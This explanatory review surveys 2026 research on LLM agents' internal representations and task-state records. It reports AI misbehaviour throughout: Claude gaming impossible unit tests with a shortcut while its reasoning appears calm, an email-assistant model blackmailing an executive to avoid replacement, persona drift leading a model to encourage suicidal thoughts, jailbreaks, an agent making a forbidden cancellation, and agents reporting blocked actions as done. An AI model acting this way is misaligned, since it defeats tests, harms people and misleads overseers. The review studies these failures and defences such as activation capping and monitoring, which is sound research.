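Similar activations didn't reliably indicate a correct answer. Average similarity was 0.90 for the 62 questions that the model usually got right and 0.93 for the 21 on which it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But some of those 21 answers may have been correct, because the scoring method looked for the reference answer's exact wording. Overall accuracy was 70% under this method. In a later experiment with more lenient scoring, the standard agent got 92% right and was consistently wrong on only four of 100 questions. If many of the answers marked wrong were right, we would expect the two groups to have similar averages.

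Despite the paper's title, its measure can't show that an agent committed *too soon*. Showing this would require a run in which the agent settled on an approach and then failed to use evidence against it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe this directly.

### Predicting and changing how runs vary

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from activations at step 4 whether a question's runs would vary a lot. Its average AUROC was 0.81 with three partial runs per question and 0.97 with ten. These figures appear to come from an easier test on only the most and least variable fifths of the questions. On all the questions, the best version of the classifier reached 0.85 with ten runs. A classifier like this could help an operator decide which tasks deserve extra runs, but it needs several runs of each task first.

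In another experiment, the researchers added an instruction at step 3 telling the agent to commit to a strategy and not change it. For comparison, they added filler text of the same length telling the agent to carry on as normal.

| | Standard agent | Filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variability in the number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
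| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction made runs 28% less variable than the filler did. Compared with the standard agent, it reduced variability by 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It showed no sign of making answers more accurate.

The filler made the activations more similar, probably because every run now contained the same extra text, but it did not make the agent's behaviour more stable. Since a prompt's wording can cause high similarity, similarity alone is weak evidence that the agent has settled.

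A small steering test was also inconclusive. The researchers pushed the activations on five questions towards those of stable, accurately answered questions. Variability fell on two questions but stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three, and the steering sometimes disrupted the model's reasoning.

### Desperation during an impossible task

Steering had clearer effects in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its activations as it read them back. To get an *emotion vector* for each emotion, they averaged its activations, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text.

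These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and feeling great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, changing only one digit of the prompt, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's account of the study, describes a coding task with impossible requirements. The model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an extremely tight time limit. Its correct solution was too slow. It then found that all the tests shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed them but wouldn't work for other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once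 the shortcut passed the tests.

This pattern could be a by-product of repeated failure, which resembles situations that make people desperate. To test this, the researchers steered the model on similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

The text didn't always reflect these changes. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was still composed and methodical. A reviewer looking for signs of distress would have missed these cases, though the shortcut might still have been visible in the code.

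Steering also affected behaviour in a test where the model, playing an email assistant, learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised this to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Anthropic reports that the released model rarely behaves like this.

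The effect of steering can reverse as the steering gets stronger. A moderate increase in "anger" made the model blackmail more often, but a large increase made it reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

### What an emotion vector represents

Sofroniew and colleagues use *functional emotions* to mean patterns of behaviour that depend on these representations and resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

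The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. They see no comparable reorganisation in the model, and argue that the vectors look more like learned meanings of emotion words. Their objection is about what counts as an emotion, and it doesn't undermine the finding that changing the vectors changes how often the model cheats.

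Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, rather than a lasting mood. When the model writes a story, they represent the characters' emotions. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, before it had decided to do anything. The model may still keep track of earlier emotions by looking back at previous tokens, but the researchers found no persistent activity that corresponds to the model's own emotional state.

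This complicates Anthropic's suggestion that developers could monitor emotion vectors for early warnings of misbehaviour. One of the study's test prompts for "desperate" comes from a user who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. An alarm based on that vector could go off whenever an agent handles a message from someone in trouble. To judge whether the alarm is useful, an operator would need to know how often it goes off in runs without misbehaviour.

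Other researchers have found similar emotion vectors in open-weight models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. This difference had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 for Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 at the best layers of two smaller models.

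The details were less consistent across models and sets of stories. In one of the smaller models, the pattern appeared in the early layers and then faded, while in the other it appeared only halfway through the layers. The correlation with human ratings of an emotion's intensity reached 0.45 with one set of stories but no more than 0.21 with the other.

A single high activation can also be hard to interpret. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens that don't express a concept. Even when a text contained the emotion word, activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. This may not be an error, because models often represent the sentiment of a passage at neutral tokens such as punctuation marks.

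Neither replication tested steering, so neither provides evidence that desperation makes other models cheat. The arrangement of the emotions is unsurprising. Sofroniew and colleagues expected far simpler representations of words to show a similar arrangement, and Hollowell found much of it in Gemma before the first layer had processed the text.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to behave like a helpful assistant, but the models can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that separates the assistant from other characters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's normal answers, and called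 the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to drop their usual identity. When playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues use the term *persona drift* for a model's movement away from the assistant end during an ordinary conversation. They simulated 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern with each of the three other models that played the user.

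A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, although "drift" may suggest a change that builds up over time. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back towards the assistant end, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. Goal drift can be harder to reverse, since some agents kept pursuing an old goal even after new instructions.

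Some conversations in which the model drifted ended badly, including one where Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. In a larger test, models whose activations were further from the assistant end after one turn were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character a model took on also mattered. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

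### Keeping activations within limits

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls below a limit:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the limit. If τ is 10 and the projection is 4, the formula adds 6 units along the axis to raise the projection to 10. If the projection is already 12, nothing changes. The cap therefore sets a minimum similarity to the assistant, despite its name.

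The researchers applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that told the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary), with no overall loss in performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation with the suicidal user, the capped model recognised the user's distress.

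Capping did not stop every jailbreak. These prompts worked 65–88% of the time without it, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of them working. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same tests they report, which may make the results look slightly too good. None of the tests involved a long agent task.

### Do coding agents drift too?

The coding conversations in that study were short and simulated. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real agent sessions, mostly software work, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied each session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model often says it has no preferences in a new conversation, but may answer "Python" after a long session. Another model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like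 an assistant), and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings of answers given after meaningless text of the same length.

On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text. In a later test on ten sessions, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6. The drop was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow over the session. Text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the agent's own history was not the cause.

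The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge model. Across all 57 sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 with one judge, but there was a small increase with another. Naming a favourite language is also not obviously a fault. Older Claude models became worse at following an instruction to output one command and nothing else, but newer models often had little trouble with strict formats.

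Ding and colleagues also tested whether steering along the Assistant Axis would reverse the change in Qwen 3 32B. Stronger steering moved the activations closer to their usual position, but the answers did not become more like an assistant's, and their average rating fell slightly. A normal reading on the axis therefore doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. However, Ding and colleagues didn't check whether steering made the text less fluent, which might have affected the ratings. They also steered only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap activations in several layers at once to get useful results.

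### What could an "unstable internal state" be?

Calling a model's internal state "unstable" could mean that its activations differ between runs of the same task, that its representation of a concept such as desperation strengthens during a run, or that it moves along the Assistant Axis. Any of these can be normal. Activations should differ between runs in which the model reads different documents, and a model writing in the voice of a ghost should move away from the assistant end of the axis. Calling a state unstable in a worrying sense requires evidence that the change was unwarranted and made the agent's behaviour worse.

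The replayed conversations in Lu and colleagues' study come closest to this standard. The harmful replies appeared without any steering, and capping the activations prevented them. But the model was only chatting with simulated users, with no tools and no long task.

In the coding experiments with Claude, desperation rose without steering, but the evidence that it causes cheating comes from steered runs. Steering can be a strong intervention. In another part of the study, Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors half as large as the model's average activation while it read descriptions of tasks. The "blissful" vector raised a task's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over a task it had previously rated equally. Natural changes in activation may have much smaller effects. Adding "calm" reduced cheating,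 which suggests that the natural level matters to some extent, but this doesn't establish how much of the cheating in ordinary runs is due to desperation.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to newer models. The Assistant Axis study included no frontier models and no models that reason before answering. Directions and the best layers to read them from vary between models, so researchers have to find them again for each one. For closed models, only the provider can do this. The large gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 in the coding sessions suggests that even models released around the same time can behave very differently.

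## What keeps an agent's picture of its task accurate over many steps?

Only people with access to a model's activations can steer them, but anyone who builds a harness can choose what the agent carries from one step to the next. Suppose an agent is managing an office purchase. At step 3 it orders spare printers, at step 9 the user cancels the order, and at step 30 the user asks how the printers are coming along. What the agent knows at that point depends on how the harness has carried the cancellation forward:

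| Method | What the agent has at step 30 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The order and, later, the cancellation | The agent relies on the order and overlooks the cancellation |
| Summary | "Ordered supplies, then revised the plan" | The summary has lost the cancellation |
| Explicit belief with probabilities | "Order almost certainly cancelled; refund unknown" | The agent wrote the belief, so it may be wrong |
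| Record kept by outside code | "Printers: CANCELLED" | The code missed the cancellation, or the agent ignores the record |

### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its reasoning between requests and used *compaction*, which shortens the record of a long conversation. At the "high" effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

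| Reasoning effort | Score with own notes only | Score with preserved reasoning and compaction | Approximate cost with own notes only | Approximate cost with preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
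| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The second harness was also cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the second was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But they may have left out why the model believed a rule or which alternatives it had ruled out. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra may have had to work out parts of the game again at each request. That would explain why extra effort generally helped in the first harness and made almost no difference in the second.

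Preserved reasoning and compaction changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Outsiders also can't see the preserved reasoning, so they can't check whether it contained a more accurate picture of the game or just saved Astra from repeating work. The scoring penalises extra actions as well as failures, so a score of 54.8% does not mean that Astra failed 45% of the levels.

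### Writing down how sure the agent is

Singh and colleagues' method, Agent-BRACE, replaces the transcript with a list of labelled claims. A *belief model* updates the list from the goal, its previous version and the latest observation, and gives each claim one of seven labels. A *policy model* chooses the next action from the goal, the updated list and the latest observation, and does not receive the rest of the history.

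Reinforcement learning trains the two models together. The policy model earns a reward only if the run succeeds. The belief model's reward has five parts:

R = format × ¼ × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

The format term removes the whole reward if the belief is badly structured. Tracking measures how well the belief takes in new facts and drops old ones:

tracking = new facts recorded ÷ all new facts × (1 − outdated claims ÷ all claims)

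If the only new fact is that the user has cancelled the printers, a belief that omits it scores zero. A belief that includes the cancellation but keeps one outdated claim among ten, such as "the printers are due on Friday", scores 0.9. To score the correctness term, a judge model checks the claims and labels against the true state. The diversity term is harder to justify because it rewards using all seven labels equally often, even when the evidence settles most of the claims.

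Singh and colleagues trained small Qwen models on one type of text game and tested them on three, with up to 100 steps per game:

| Average success over three games | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model not trained with the policy | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary by an untrained summariser | 39.4% | 45.3% |
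| Reinforcement learning with the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

Replacing the belief with a plain summary lowered the score by about 34 percentage points, but it also removed the belief model's training. Without that training, the labelled belief scored only 11 to 12 points higher than the summary. Most of the gap therefore came from training the belief model to write beliefs that the policy model could use.

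The method did not always perform best. In the cooking game, the 4B version succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 69.5% for the untrained model. Its labels were also less accurate than the paper suggests. Singh and colleagues write that the Brier score stayed below the 0.25 expected by chance, but its lowest value was about 0.28. Part of this error comes from the scoring, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, although 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" in the early steps were true. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time.

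A compact record can also work without probabilities. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short description of their progress, the actions they had tried at the current stage, and any observations worth saving. An 8B model completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same trajectories. But a separate test with a 1B model on household tasks suggests that much of this gain came from better training examples. Training the model on actions that advanced the task raised its success rate from 48.5% to 84.5% while it still kept its full history. Adding the compact record raised the rate to 90.0% and halved input tokens. When Singh and colleagues retested PABU on the cooking game with Qwen3-4B, it succeeded only 32.5% of the time, far less often than the untrained model.

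### Are exact probabilities better than words?

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) used outside code to calculate the probabilities with Bayes' rule and showed GPT-4o only the result. It compared this with GPT-4o keeping its own belief in plain language.

In their first test, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or pay 1 point to listen, which indicates the right side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other costs 100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average:

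0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After two readings that agree, the chance of being right is 97%, and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average. It is therefore worth giving up points to listen again.

With its plain-language belief, GPT-4o opened a door after the first reading in all 40 games and chose correctly in 32 of them (80%), as did a version that kept no belief. With the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38 games (95%).

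This is weak evidence that probabilities work better than words. In a second batch of 25 games, the same agent with calculated probabilities succeeded in only 84%. The outside code also used the sound's exact reliability and updated the probabilities itself, so the test changed what did the calculation as well as how the belief was expressed. In a larger task, with a simulated network of six machines that might be vulnerable to attack, the plain-language version earned more on average (7.9 points against −2.8), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

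The approach also requires a complete list of possible states and the probability of each observation. The paper's abstract describes six comparison methods and a replication on an open-weight model, but the researchers ran only three of the planned methods, including their own, and did not run the replication.

### Checking the belief and noticing when the agent is stuck

In Progression of States, from Luo and colleagues, the agent records the relevant objects, their states and how they relate, each with a level of confidence and any supporting evidence. It also lists what it still has to find out and do. For the cancelled printers, it might record that the order is cancelled, that it still has to find out whether the supplier has confirmed, and that it still has to request the refund. The method doesn't need training or a full mathematical model of the environment.

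After each observation, the agent drafts an updated belief. A separate call to the same model, the *Belief Sentinel*, checks the draft for contradictions, either within itself or with the evidence. If the draft lists the printers as both cancelled and awaiting delivery, the Sentinel flags the contradiction, and the agent revises the draft before it acts.

A consistent belief doesn't help if the agent keeps repeating itself, so the method also looks for *belief trapping*, in which the agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. It calculates a health score over a window of recent steps:

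H = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)]

P is the share of open questions, or of unfinished actions, that have stayed unresolved throughout the window. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the belief returns to an earlier state. The outer maximum takes the worse of the results for open questions and unfinished actions. Suppose all the unfinished actions have stayed unfinished, 80% of the steps brought no progress and R is 0.5. If the result for open questions is better, H is 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

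If H falls below a threshold, the method restricts what the agent may do next. For example, an agent that keeps repeating a sequence of actions has to break it, and one that is missing information has to gather evidence that could distinguish between the possibilities.

Luo and colleagues tested three recent models on household tasks (ALFWorld), tasks with long environment descriptions (LOCA-Bench), software failures (RCA-100) and medical diagnosis (ClinDiag). The table gives success with the raw transcript, then with Progression of States:

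| Model | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63% → 89% | 44% → 56% | 24% → 39% | 39% → 45% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81% → 94% | 70% → 74% | 37% → 51% | 49% → 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% → 97% | 63% → 71% | 32% → 50% | 47% → 52% |

The other memory methods in the study did not reliably beat the raw transcript. One that kept only the history it predicted to be relevant scored 25 to 28 points lower on LOCA-Bench.

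When the three models wrote down their beliefs without the consistency check, they scored about the same on LOCA-Bench as with the raw transcript, and Kimi-K3 scored slightly worse. On medical diagnosis, removing the check lowered scores by less than one point. Removing the detection of trapping and the recovery steps lowered scores on all four benchmarks.

With Qwen3.7-Plus, the method used 1.8 million tokens per software failure, mostly to write and check the belief. That is about five times as many as the simpler agent used with the raw transcript, so the simpler agent could have tried each case five times with the same number of tokens. The extra tokens may be easier to justify on very long tasks. When the environment descriptions in LOCA-Bench grew to 256,000 tokens, Progression of States beat the best alternative by 11 to 16 points.

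### Showing, telling and enforcing

An agent can have an accurate record of its task and still act against it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how firmly a record must constrain an agent to make a difference.

In their main test, the agent carries out a purchasing project over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway, and later asks about finished or cancelled steps. Outside code marks a step as done only when the agent has produced a valid receipt for it. The agent then works under one of four conditions:

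- *Transcript*: it has only the plan and the conversation.
- *Shown*: it also sees an accurate checklist at every turn.
- *Told*: it gets an instruction for the current request, such as "ALREADY DONE" or "CANCELLED", which it can disobey.
- *Enforced*: it gets the instruction, and the code blocks any action that violates the record.

In one run, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user mentioned the certificate again under a new order number but didn't ask for another. The agent acknowledged in its reply that the checklist showed the step as done, then booked the certificate again. When the code notified the agent that the step was done, the agent booked nothing.

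For ten-step projects and Qwen3-235B without reasoning, the share of runs with no mistakes was:

| Condition | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Shown | 55% | 79% |
| Told | 84% | 90% |
| Enforced | 98% | 98% |

The strict score counts a booking whenever the agent writes the step's code and the new order number, even if it is refusing to repeat the step. The checklist looks much more useful under the lenient score, which doesn't count these refusals as bookings.

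Stronger reasoning also reduced the need for outside control. With reasoning switched on and only the transcript to work from, Qwen3-235B completed 80% of the ten-step projects without a mistake. On larger projects, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, also working from the transcript, completed all 32 when the instructions included the rule that each step should happen only once, and 16 of 32 when they didn't.

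Zhang and colleagues then turned to the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agent's own model converted the airline's policy into rules that code could check against the database. Qwen3-235B had 100 conversations under each condition, with the full policy in its prompt every time:

| Condition | Success | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant state shown | 52% | 4 |
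| Warned once, then free to proceed | 49% | 8 |
| Enforced | 54% | 0 |

All three methods helped, but the differences in success between them could be due to chance. Only enforcement prevented every forbidden change. After a warning, the agent sometimes made the change anyway. In one conversation, it cancelled an ineligible booking as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation.

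Enforcement made no clear difference for the newer Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded 73% of the time without it and 75.5% with it. The rules could have caught a mistake in only 3.5% of its conversations, compared with 24% for the 235B model. Most of the 35B model's wrongful changes were permitted actions with wrong details, such as the wrong flight, which eligibility rules cannot detect.

### When the record is wrong

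An agent that follows a wrong record can do worse than one with no record. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PM-Bench, where an agent has to remember its intentions over a simulated week and act when the right cue appears. A separate call to the same model judged which actions were due, and the code blocked all others. For Qwen3.6-35B, this judge identified 37% of the due actions. The code blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The agent's score, which combines missed actions and false alarms, was 0.55 with this setup, 0.63 when the agent had only the transcript, and 0.72 when it saw its list of intentions.

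Even a small error rate matters over many turns. When another model reworded the user's requests in the purchasing project, the code still matched 97.6% of them to the right step. But success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement, and from 92% to 58% when the agent was only told what to do. One wrong match can make an agent that follows instructions skip a step it still has to complete.

Blocked actions can also lead to false reports. The code initially notified the agent of a blocked booking only at the next turn, and in 70 of 86 cases, Qwen3.6-35B replied as if the booking were complete. Notifying the agent within the same turn eliminated the problem.

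### Is the written belief the one the agent acts on?

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own status list. Under strict scoring, the agent did better with this list than with the accurate checklist, succeeding 70% of the time on ten-step projects, though lenient scoring almost removed the difference. In 44 of the 46 cases where the agent wrongly repeated the step under discussion, it had already marked that step as done on its own list. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in games with hidden information, where models made poor use of their own stated beliefs.

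The wording of a record may affect whether the agent uses it. In one version, a search tool retrieved earlier exchanges word for word and added them to the transcript. The agent never repeated a step whose receipt appeared in the retrieved text. When a memory system paraphrased the same facts, the agent often repeated steps that the paraphrase described as complete.

Agent-BRACE and the Belief-State Engine avoid part of this problem by hiding the earlier history from the model that chooses the action. That model may still choose badly, and it can't use the transcript to notice that the belief is wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test whether showing GPT-4o the recent history would make its decisions worse, but did not run the test.

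Training an agent on one record format can also make it dependent on that format. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen models tasks that required 16 operations on data tables. The *full* view showed the contents of every table, while the *compact* view showed only those needed for the next correct action. After training on the compact view, a 1.7B model completed all 50 test tasks in that view and none in the full view. The result was the same in three separate training runs.

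The compact view gave the model a hint by hiding everything the next step didn't need. To test a view without this hint, Nie and colleagues trained other models with a view that showed only the two newest tables. These models completed 38 to 44 of the 50 tasks in that view but only two in the full view. Training on a mix of full and compact views did not solve the problem either.

An 8B model trained on the full view completed all 50 tasks in both views. In a different environment, a 27B model trained on compact records chose the right next action more often in both formats. So the failure to transfer between formats is not universal, but an agent that works well with one kind of record needs testing again if its developer changes the harness.
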